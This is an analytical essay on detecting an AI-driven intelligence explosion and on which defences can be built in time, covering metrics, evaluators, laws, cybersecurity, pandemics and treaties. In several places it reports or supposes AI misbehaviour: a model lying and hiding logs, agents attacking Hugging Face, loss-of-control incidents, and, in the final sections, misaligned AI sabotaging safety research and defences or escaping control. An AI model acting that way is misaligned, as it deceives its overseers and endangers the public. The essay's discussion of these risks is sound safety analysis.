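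She most wants to hear about cases in real use where a model lied about something important and covered up the logs. Such reports would embarrass a company, which is a good reason not to rely on it to volunteer them.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues pay more attention to oversight, and want to track the gap between how much AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose people on a team check all its experiments. If AI then triples the number of experiments, but people only have time to check as many as before, they will check a third of them. The gap could widen further if AI made more mistakes than people do, or narrow if AI helped with the checking.

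Any one of these numbers could be misleading. A company might have fewer researchers because AI replaced them or because a rival hired them, and compute might take up more of its budget because chips became more expensive. The metrics are more informative together. For example, if AI took a growing part in major decisions while its work contained more and more defects, that would be a serious warning even if neither trend was alarming on its own.

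Some of the metrics would take little effort to collect, because a company already knows how many researchers it employs and what it spends on compute. Reviewing past work for defects takes the most effort, and the results come late because someone has to find the defects first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes this criticism, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues had themselves acknowledged.

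The spending figures bear most directly on how much time is left, while most of the other indicators show how far automation has gone. Knowing how a company divides its money between people, experiments and AI labour would help researchers estimate r, the returns to research effort, and so whether the loop is likely to speed up or slow down.

Cotra would also watch the rest of the supply chain, including chip design, chip factories and the companies that make the factories' machines. A sign there would matter most if the slow-takeoff view is right. She would look at the heaviest users of AI in any industry too. For instance, if a solar panel factory adopted AI thoroughly, she could measure whether it made panels faster or better. Few people have worked on such measures. In late 2023, Cotra invited funding proposals for harder benchmarks and for other kinds of evidence, and the call for other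 evidence drew much less interest.

### How soon could the data show an acceleration?

Even with perfect records, an acceleration might take a long time to detect, because discoveries arrive irregularly. Li and colleagues used a simple model to calculate how long.

In the model, progress comes as separate "ideas", each of which improves the software by the same percentage. The waits between ideas are random and follow an exponential distribution, so about 39% are less than half the average and about 14% are more than twice the average. A run of quick discoveries could therefore just be luck. The average wait stays the same if progress is steady, but each idea shortens it slightly if the software loop is accelerating.

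Let h be the improvement from one idea, so that h = 0.01 means 1%, and let ε be the exponent from the growth law. Each idea then raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by:

ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

An observer looks at the first n waiting times and decides once whether progress is steady or accelerating. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the number of ideas needed is approximately:

n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

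The exponent comes from how evidence builds up. After k ideas, the logarithms of the arrival rate predicted by the two hypotheses differ by kℓ, and the next waiting time adds evidence proportional to (kℓ)². Over n ideas, the total evidence is proportional to ℓ² × n³. Setting this total to the amount needed to tell the hypotheses apart reliably gives the formula.

Li and colleagues call this the cube-root law. For small ideas, if overall progress stays the same, the time an observer needs to reach a conclusion grows roughly with the cube root of the ideas' size. If ideas are half as big but arrive twice as often, the observer needs about 59% more of them but reaches a conclusion about 21% sooner.

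The table uses ε = 0.39 and assumes that software initially doubles every 4.5 months. The time left is the time until T*, when the growth law gives infinitely good software. In this version of the model, T* is random.

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to a verdict | Average time left | 90% range for time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
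| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

If progress consists of many small improvements, an observer can reach a conclusion after six or seven months of data, with about ten months left. If it comes in doublings, the observer can reach one only when progress is about ten times as fast as at the start, with less than two months left.

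These results assume an observer who sees every idea and knows the initial rate, when the acceleration would begin, and how strong it would be. If the initial rate is unknown, Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that the test needs about 1.6 times as many ideas. In the 1% case, the test would then need about 206 ideas and give a result after nine months, with seven and a half months left. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed amount of data can rule out acceleration, because a weak enough acceleration looks just like steady progress.

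Real observers mostly see new models rather than individual ideas. When a model combines 50 small improvements, outsiders learn less about when each one arrived, so they can't do better with this data than someone who has the company's full records.

The model leaves out limits on compute and data, ideas that come in clusters, setbacks, and any eventual ceiling on software. Its test also doesn't account for the months it takes to train a model. Some of these omissions make the result too optimistic, and one makes it too pessimistic. Li and colleagues present the times as illustrations, not forecasts. An evaluator inside a company could also look at staff surveys, code reviews and the company's use of compute, which might show that AI was taking over research before the pace of ideas had changed enough to measure.

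Detecting an acceleration wouldn't show how much longer it would last. With doubling-sized ideas and known parameters, the 90% range for the remaining time always runs from about half the average to 1.7 times the average. If the average is two years, the range is about one year to three and a half years. If it is two months, the range is still about one month to three and a half months.

Uncertainty about r matters even more. Li and colleagues tried a spread of values that matches one published interval, from 0.73 to 2.09. With that spread, the loop has a 74% chance of accelerating. If it does, the median time to T* is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

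### Where to set the threshold

Companies have begun to publish some of these indicators without saying what values would make them act. Anthropic reports on its staff's productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to oversee AI agents, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that the company has not proposed levels at which these measures would trigger limits.

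Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress itself is a doubling, but METR's estimate shows that the threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. If it counts as crossed when the top of METR's confidence interval passes two, it has already been crossed. If it depends on the central estimate, now 1.9, it is about to be crossed, and if the whole interval must be above two, that might take many more months. The choice between these rules could matter as much as the choice of threshold.

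One sensible way to choose a threshold is to base it on how long the response takes. In the model by Li and colleagues, with doubling-sized ideas, the average time left is 4.2 times software's current doubling time. A 12-month project has a 95% chance of finishing before T* only if it starts while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. A six-month project has the same chance if it starts when the doubling time is 2.8 months.

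Chan and colleagues put the current doubling time at 4.5 months and count from full automation. By this standard, a 12-month project would have to begin at least two months before AI research was fully automated. The true deadline is probably earlier, since AI could escape human control well before T*. The exact figures depend on the model, but it seems right that waiting for proof of an explosion probably means starting too late on any defence that takes a year or more. The alarm would have to rely on earlier signs, such as AI reviewing its own code.

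### Who could look inside the companies?

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks come from models that a company is already using internally. Evaluators also need to examine the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

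In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had started giving a team from METR this access by 15 October. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's November report on Anthropic is the best evidence so far that such access is useful, because it used unreleased models' scores, which outsiders could not have found in public data.

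Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

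OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people there for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, including during internal use.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans to test the company's monitoring.
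- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

All this work concerns alignment, safeguards and monitoring. It might reveal that a model is working against its developers, but none of the four is responsible for measuring how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. The programme therefore provides a much weaker warning about the length of the window than METR's study of Anthropic does. OpenAI has since released data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, which could help outsiders track its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the release an excellent sign.

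He also welcomes the four assessors but thinks the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's team is contacted by an employee who isn't on an approved list, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

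Staff may also be afraid to talk. Before the programme began, OpenAI fired three employees, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the three says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Such fear is a serious problem for this kind of monitoring, because an employee may be the first to notice that a team has stopped checking what its AI does.

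Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But the terms do include one useful protection. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know where the gaps were.

### Do the laws cover models that stay inside a company?

Evaluators work inside both companies with the companies' agreement, and the companies could change the terms. Laws could be more dependable, but the existing ones were not designed to detect an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues looked at the main reporting rules, including those of California, New York and the EU. They concluded that each either inadequately covers AI research inside companies or doesn't specify which indicators companies must report.

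California's law, SB 53, covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. But they don't have to report what share of research AI does or how fast software is improving, so a company could comply without revealing that its progress had doubled in speed.

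New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Cotra groups it with SB 53 as a law built around transparency. She also stresses the importance of protecting whistleblowers, who could reveal what a company's official reports leave out.

In the EU, the duties on developers of general-purpose AI apply mainly to models they place on the market. These duties are poorly suited to a model that speeds up its developer's research for months before release.

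Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standardised reports on the indicators in the table above, sent to officials and outside auditors. Governments could also require an independent evaluation before a company starts using a new model internally, or place auditors inside the companies permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The strictest requirements would apply only to companies whose AI was among the most capable at AI research, or above a set level of capability at it.

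Public information about incidents may also be very incomplete. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is even roughly right, outsiders counting serious incidents would have missed most of them.

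### Should the reports be public?

The most informative indicators are often the ones companies most want to keep secret. Rivals are more likely to copy a company if they learn it is finding new algorithms very quickly, and investors may leave if they learn that progress is slow. Publishing the figures could also shorten the window by prompting competitors to automate their own research sooner.

Companies could give their figures to a third party that publishes only an industry average. Cotra points out that, with so few companies, people might guess which one caused a change in the average. If the average covered only two companies, each could work out the other's figure exactly.

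Companies could instead report confidentially to a government. Wiblin used to work at Australia's Productivity Commission, which had the power to demand almost any document from any company in the country but rarely used it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think confidential reporting would suit four of their metrics: AI's use in major decisions, its attempts to subvert research, how companies divide their compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute.

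Cotra prefers publishing the data, though she thinks telling only a government is better than telling nobody. Researchers are still working out which indicators matter, so an agency can't just check the numbers against a list. She doubts that an office of 10 or even 50 people could interpret the evidence quickly, feel confident enough to sound an alarm, and get others to listen. Publication would let many more experts examine the data, including those who regard an intelligence explosion as science fiction.

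Her argument is strongest for the overall pace of progress and the share of research that AI does, because outsiders could learn a great deal from these figures without seeing the methods behind them. The details of training methods and compute can go to evaluators and officials. METR's report on Anthropic roughly followed this approach, with the public getting the main estimate and its range while Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. That is far better than silence, but sceptics, who are the most important people to convince of a warning, have to trust METR.

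### How many false alarms are worth accepting?

The test in the model by Li and colleagues treats a false alarm and a missed acceleration as equally bad, but their consequences differ. A false alarm might hold up useful technology and make the next warning easier to ignore. Cotra notes that people who expect slow change already explain such warnings by saying that people always expect the latest technology to transform the economy and have always been wrong. A late alarm loses time that can't be recovered.

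If missing a real acceleration would do 20 times as much harm as responding to a false one, responding is worthwhile once the probability of an acceleration passes 1/21, or about 5%. If missing it would do only three times as much harm, the threshold is 25%. Some responses would do more harm than others if the alarm were false, so using a single threshold for all of them makes little sense. Asking companties to report monthly instead of quarterly would do little harm, so weak evidence could justify it. Halting a company's research would require much stronger evidence.

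Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and someone runs it on fresh data every quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is about 46%. Requiring a positive result in two successive quarters would cut that chance to under 3%, assuming the results are independent. It would also delay a true alarm by at least three months, which is a quarter of a 12-month window.

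People could ease this trade-off by agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence. Cotra is enthusiastic about the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Experts on AI Panel, which asks AI experts, economists and forecasters with strong records detailed questions about the next six months, year and five years. The questions cover benchmark scores and events such as companies saying that AI has slowed their hiring. If sceptics had said beforehand that they did not expect AI to be reviewing most of a company's code by some date, and it then was, they would find the result harder to explain away.

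## Which defences can AI speed up, and which take years regardless?

An alarm is only useful if people can finish a defence in the time that remains. A defence's lead time runs from the decision to build it until it is in place. Part of that time goes on thinking, such as designing a product, writing software or analysing data, and AI can speed this part up. The rest goes on physical and institutional steps, such as building a factory, running a medical trial or getting a law through parliament, and faster thinking does little to shorten them. This gives a simple rule:

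lead time = physical and institutional steps + (thinking steps ÷ speed-up factor)

Suppose a hypothetical new factory for protective masks needs six months of design and 30 months of construction. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the lead time falls from 36 months to 30.6. Making the design work a thousand times as fast would save only another 18 days.

The factory would fit easily into a six-year window, but not into a one- or two-year window. Starting before the window opens would mean doing the design work at ordinary speed, which brings the lead time back up to 36 months.

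| Length of window | If work starts when the window opens | Latest possible start |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 18.6 months late | Two years before the window opens |
| Two years | 6.6 months late | One year before it opens |
| Six years | 41.4 months to spare | Almost three and a half years after it opens |

People can overlap the slow steps if they are willing to risk the money, for example by ordering machinery before the design is final. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that robots might eventually make protective equipment much faster than people can. If robots halved the construction time in the example, the lead time would be 15.6 months, and the factory would be ready within a two-year window. But someone has to build the robots first, and on the fast-takeoff view AI becomes dangerous before there are many of them.

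### Computer security: finding flaws is no longer the slow part

Software should be one of the easiest things to defend quickly, since a fix is only text and can reach users over the internet in minutes. Cotra hopes defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers use similar AI to find them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried something like this by giving defenders early access to strong models.

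Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations. They received Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public because it lacked adequate safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and several were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

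Fixes have come much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find there:

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
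| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Some reports went straight to maintainers without an outside review, so the stages don't form a strict sequence. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or 14%. Anthropic noted at the time that most maintainers were still within the usual 90-day period for producing a fix. That explains fewer of the unpatched flaws now, though many of the reports are still recent.

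The outside reviews are also a bottleneck. Even if the firms did all 6,376 reviews after Glasswing began, they would need almost three more years to review the remaining candidates at the same pace.

Some critics doubt that the programme has achieved much. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. The security company VulnCheck has since gone through Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws and found only 217 marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Between early September and early November, the list of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000, while the number of fixes grew by 15.

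The figure of 217 is probably too low, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic. But even by the higher count of 629, the great majority of reported flaws have no known fix.

The quality of the reports also matters, because every false one takes up a maintainer's time. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed. Results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its reports came through a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Of the 34 published reports, curl's maintainers judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, and they had yet to assess the other nine.

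OpenAI reports many more fixes than Anthropic. Its security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June, according to *Daybreak* (2026). People had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automated checks had counted about 500,000 more. OpenAI doesn't say how serious these flaws were, so the totals aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

How quickly a flaw is patched may depend largely on who controls the code. Anthropic says businesses used its security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own software. An open-source maintainer has to understand a stranger's report, check that the flaw is real and make sure the fix doesn't break anything else. The Linux Foundation and Harvard found that in 94% of the widely used projects they studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Some maintainers have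 asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Money and skilled help can relieve this shortage. In August, Anthropic launched a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays security researchers to check flaws and fixes before maintainers see them. Its first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of patches that maintainers accepted. The sample is small, but it suggests that AI and a few experts can shorten the slow steps by doing the maintainers' checking for them.

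Users then have to install the fix. Anthropic's count of patched flaws doesn't measure how many have done so. Attackers can also use a published fix to learn where the flaw was. Updating a browser is easy, but a hospital or a power company may need to test an update first because it could interrupt service. If AI cuts the time to find a flaw from 60 days to one, but checking, patching and installing still take 120 days, the whole process takes 121 days instead of 180.

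So far, attackers don't seem to have made much use of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 of them and found evidence of real attacks using only two. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or few attackers may yet have a model that can exploit them cheaply.

### How long is the defenders' head start?

Defenders have a second deadline besides the end of the window, because their advantage lasts only until attackers get AI with the same abilities. One way to estimate how long that will take is to use the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and in models that anyone can download. Epoch AI puts this lag at about four months. For cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates four to seven months.

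These figures are only a rough guide to the head start. They describe past models, and an open model that matches a closed one on tests may do worse in a long attack on a real network. Defenders get a longer head start than the gap between public releases if a company gives them a model months before releasing it. But thieves could end the head start immediately by stealing a model, and some attackers may get dangerous help from closed models long before an open one catches up.

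Anthropic expected a somewhat longer head start for Mythos Preview. In June, it said many other AI companies would probably have comparable models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). That would give Glasswing's first partners, who had started in April, a head start of about eight to 14 months. The roughly 150 organisations Anthropic was adding in June would have six to 12 months at most, and less if joining took time.

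A four-month head start is barely enough for one round of fixes. Researchers conventionally give a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If defenders find a flaw on the first day and the developer takes all 90 days, users have about a month to install the fix before open models catch up. If defenders find it in the second month, the fix may come only after attackers can find the same flaw.

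Defenders can gain time by getting access sooner. In August, OpenAI opened its most permissive security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to approved researchers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the model completed 95% of the advanced and potentially harmful security requests in the company's test, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. A defender without approval therefore misses much of what the technology can do. Checking applicants is sensible because the same abilities are useful for attacks, but a hospital that waited two months for approval would lose half of a four-month head start.

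OpenAI had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of one operating system. These flaws could give an attacker greater control of a computer, and OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and fix them. With so many flaws in one piece of software, defenders may gain more by spending the next month of a head start on fixing them than on looking for more.

### Protection against disease: designs take days, supplies take years

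COVID-19 showed that design takes up little of a vaccine's lead time. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. It gave the first volunteer a dose in March, and US regulators authorised emergency use in December. If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have cut only two days from a wait of more than 11 months.

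Making and distributing enough doses took longer still. A year after the first authorisations, only about half the world's people had received a full course of any COVID-19 vaccine. Even this response was exceptionally fast. The US Food and Drug Administration normally aims to decide on an application within ten months of accepting it, or six if it gives the application priority, and companies can apply only after years of research and trials.

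AI could shorten part of vaccine development by predicting which vaccines will fail, so that companies run fewer useless trials. But a large trial still has to wait until enough volunteers have encountered the disease. Governments can also save time by preparing trial sites and testing general vaccine designs in advance, or by paying companies to make doses before the trials finish, as the US did in 2020.

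Better detection would give every other defence more time. The usual PCR tests look for known genetic sequences. Broader sequencing of samples from sewage or airports could reveal a new pathogen, and AI could help pick out the suspicious sequences. If infections double every three days, an outbreak detected two weeks earlier will have infected about one twenty-fifth as many people. But AI can only analyse samples that someone has collected, so laboratories and collection sites have to exist before the outbreak starts.

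Unlike a vaccine, protective equipment works without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming, but it is hard to produce quickly in large amounts. The manufacturer 3M said in March 2020 that it had doubled its output of N95 respirators (masks that filter out fine particles) to nearly 100 million a month, and that doubling it again would take up to another year. Wiblin imagined an AI that designs a brilliant protective device and tells people to make ten billion of them, which would take more than eight years at 100 million a month.

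Other manufacturers would help, and AI might invent a mask that is easier to make. But if governments already have masks in storage, they only have to distribute them. Cotra considers stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines a prime example of work to start now, because they take a long time to build up and AI may not help much with them when it first becomes dangerous. Stockpiles expire, though, and many disposable respirators last about five years in storage. If the danger might be further away than that, reusable respirators and spare factory capacity would be a better investment.

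Clean air also protects against unknown pathogens, and people benefit without having to do anything. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can all reduce the spread of disease indoors, but workers have to install them building by building. A country with a million public buildings and enough workers to equip 20,000 a month would need 50 months to finish, however well AI designed the lamps. If it started with the 50,000 most important buildings, such as hospitals and power plants, it could equip those in two and a half months.

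### Better decisions: tools can arrive long before anyone uses them

Cotra would also like AI to help people find the truth, negotiate and work out policies that many of them can accept. These tools are mostly software, so developers might build them quickly once AI is good enough. Getting people to trust and use them would take longer.

Trust in AI forecasters takes time to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill and Moorhouse published in 2025 with the research organisation Forethought, suggests that AI forecasters could earn trust by building a strong record, and that this trust might extend to questions whose answers are harder to check. But if an AI forecasts events a year ahead, nobody can score its first answers for a year, however quickly the AI produces them. Questions about the next month would give 12 rounds of results in that time, though those results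 might be a poor guide to how well the AI predicts slower changes. Developers should therefore start collecting records with today's models, even if later ones will be better.

There is some evidence that AI can improve people's reasoning. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. This doesn't show that a president would take an AI's advice in a crisis. Officials often choose advisers for their loyalty or personal ties, and might choose an AI that agrees with them for similar reasons.

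MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Suppose a department needs 12 months to approve and buy a new system. Even if AI cuts the time to write the software from six months to a week, the department would still wait more than a year and miss a one-year window. Security checks and contracts that cover future models in advance would shorten the wait much more than faster programming.

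In negotiations, AI could search through far more possible deals than human diplomats can. It might also help when each side has secrets that would weaken its position if the other side knew them. Two AI delegates could share the secrets with each other, report only the agreement and then forget everything else. (Both sides would need good reason to believe that the delegates really forgot.)

A deal is worth little if the parties can't check that the others are keeping to it, and some verification tools take much longer to prepare than others. AI could quickly learn to look for suspicious activity in satellite images that governments already have. But if an agreement limited the use of AI chips, inspectors might need special hardware in data centres around the world, which would first have to be designed, manufactured and installed.

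Past treaties show that the institutional steps can take weeks or years. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 but didn't come into force until April 1997. An AI that wrote the text in an afternoon wouldn't have removed that wait. In 1963, the treaty banning most nuclear tests came into force about nine weeks after the US, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it. Governments can act quickly if they want to, but those three had already spent years discussing a test ban. The rule is therefore less reliable for institutions than for factories, because a crisis can turn years into weeks and a dispute can stop the process altogether.

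Fast technological change also leaves less time to decide. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the decisions, thought that with only 24 hours to choose, the US would probably have taken a much riskier course. AI advisers could prepare options in seconds, but leaders would still need time to understand them and consult others.

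### Would defenders gain the same powers as attackers?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that the *AI 2027* scenario underestimates defenders. In its worse ending, a superintelligent AI releases quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin points out that the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that it gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences about where they are today.

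He proposes combining several defences against disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, fast tests followed by isolation might cut it threefold, and stronger immune systems might cut it by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of 10- to 20-fold. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

The result depends on how widely people use the defences. One person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. If the number is 15, an 18-fold reduction in transmission leaves 0.8 new infections per case and the outbreak shrinks, but a tenfold reduction leaves 1.5 and it grows. If only half of transmission happens in places with cleaner air, the cleaner air reduces total transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of four, and the three defences together reduce it only about sevenfold.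 Measles would still spread, but a sevenfold reduction would be more than enough to stop a disease like the original form of COVID-19, with which each person infected about three others. Partial protection is therefore valuable, although a weapon designed to get around it might spread better than any natural disease.

Buterin is also more optimistic about computer security than many experts. If defenders have AI that is very good at finding bugs, he expects developers to use it on their code before release, leaving attackers few serious flaws in the most important systems. He cites a long-term fall in bugs per line of carefully written code, but this evidence is weak because he took it from a survey by an AI research tool. Mozilla's results with Firefox are better evidence that AI bug-finding tools can help. They are weaker evidence for the old software that hospitals and power companies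 already run, and the backlog in open-source projects suggests that reaching a safer state could take years.

On lead times, he replies that AI would shorten the physical steps too. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. This is a good objection to the scenario as written, because anyone who assumes a huge industrial boom for the attacker has to explain why nobody else benefits from it.

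This answer is weaker on the fast-takeoff view, in which AI becomes dangerous before any such boom. Attackers and defenders would then face the same physical limits, but the limits would slow defenders more. A pathogen copies itself, so an attacker might need only one laboratory, while defenders would need equipment in millions of buildings. The attacker's slow steps might take months, while the defenders' might take years.

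Buterin accepts that many of his proposals would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, and that his argument is stronger if powerful AI arrives later. But he doesn't think defenders need to win completely. If an attack had a high chance of even partly failing, an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk it. This could deter an AI that values its position and expects to be around for a long time, but it would be less effective against a group that wants to cause mass death whatever happens to its members.

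Buterin also wants to make powerful AI widely available, so that no single system gets too far ahead. Open models would help with this, but they would also shorten defenders' head start against criminals. Giving a large and varied group of defenders early access might preserve more of both the wide access and the head start. For instance, Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that serves their interests and warns them about manipulation. He thinks it might be enough at first if politicians, civil servants and key company staff had such tools. Developers could reach a few thousand decision-makers much sooner than the whole public.

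### What has to start before the window opens

The work to start first is work whose slow steps alone take longer than the window might last. This includes factories, stockpiles, clean air in important buildings, networks for detecting new diseases and any special hardware for checking compliance with agreements. Governments could leave some of this until the window opens if it lasts six years, but they would need to have begun most of it by then if it lasts only one. Much of the equipment would also be useful against natural pandemics, so starting early wouldn't be a complete waste if the window turned out to be long or the danger never came.

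Institutions also need to start early, but the first steps require few resources. Governments can approve AI systems for sensitive work, train staff to use them, and draft emergency laws and agreements in advance. It is hard to predict how long the later steps would take, which is a reason to complete the predictable ones first.

Some agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one country had clearly won, it would have little reason to share, and faster negotiation would not change that.

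The most urgent task in computer security is to find more people who can check and install fixes. Projects that already have a long backlog can put off looking for more flaws, except where a flaw would be especially dangerous. Organisations that run old equipment should start replacing it or disconnecting it from the internet, since it may never get a fix.

Much of the intellectual work on defences can wait for better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in spending more on manual searches for drug candidates if AI will soon be far better at finding them. Researchers could instead collect the data and build the software that a future AI system will need, so that it becomes useful a few months sooner. Those months might decide whether a defence is ready before an attack. This assumes that people can trust AI to do defensive work and that AI companies will set aside enough computing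 power for it.

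## Would AI labour be trustworthy, and would it be assigned to defence?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to help make later AI safe. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that under their public safety plans, AI would do more of the work as it improves, though some are more explicit than others about expecting a period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research. People would hand over more of the research as they came to trust the AI.

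Carlsmith describes two feedback loops behind this plan. In the capability loop, AI improves AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can control to get better at controlling AI, so that they can safely use a more capable system next. The plan works only if the safety loop outpaces the capability loop or slows it down. AI could help with either, for example by finding better alignment methods or by helping governments check that companies are keeping to a limit. Carlsmith thinks that if capability research had millions of AI workers while safety research still depended on people, AI would probably soon become too capable to control, unless developers held back for a long time.

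In a later essay, Carlsmith proposes aiming first for AI that people can trust to do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than a safe superintelligence, and that it would let people do far more research in the time left.

He takes three objections most seriously. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, in which case they can't train AI to do good research or know when to rely on its work. A power-seeking AI may deliberately do safety research badly while doing capability research well. And any AI capable enough to help may already be able to disempower humanity. His replies to the first two objections depend on how well people can check what AI produces.

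Carlsmith also worries that there may be too little time and investment, and that AIs may develop the skills for safety research later than those for capability research. He has no clever solution to these practical problems, and thinks developers would have to make the time and do the work.

### Why a misaligned AI might sabotage any defence

Wiblin suggested to Cotra that alignment is the worst problem to give to an AI you don't trust, because you would be asking it to fix itself. He thought other problems, such as protecting against new weapons, were more natural tasks for AI.

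Cotra disagreed, because an AI that wants the option of threatening people with a biological weapon later has a reason to do poor work on vaccines and disease detection now. An AI that wants to take over would also prefer power grids to stay easy to hack. It might even have a reason to give bad help with forecasting or political decisions, since people who reason better are more likely to notice that the AI is misaligned. All these tasks would be easier if developers could be sure of the AI's motives, but the plan has to work while they are still unsure.

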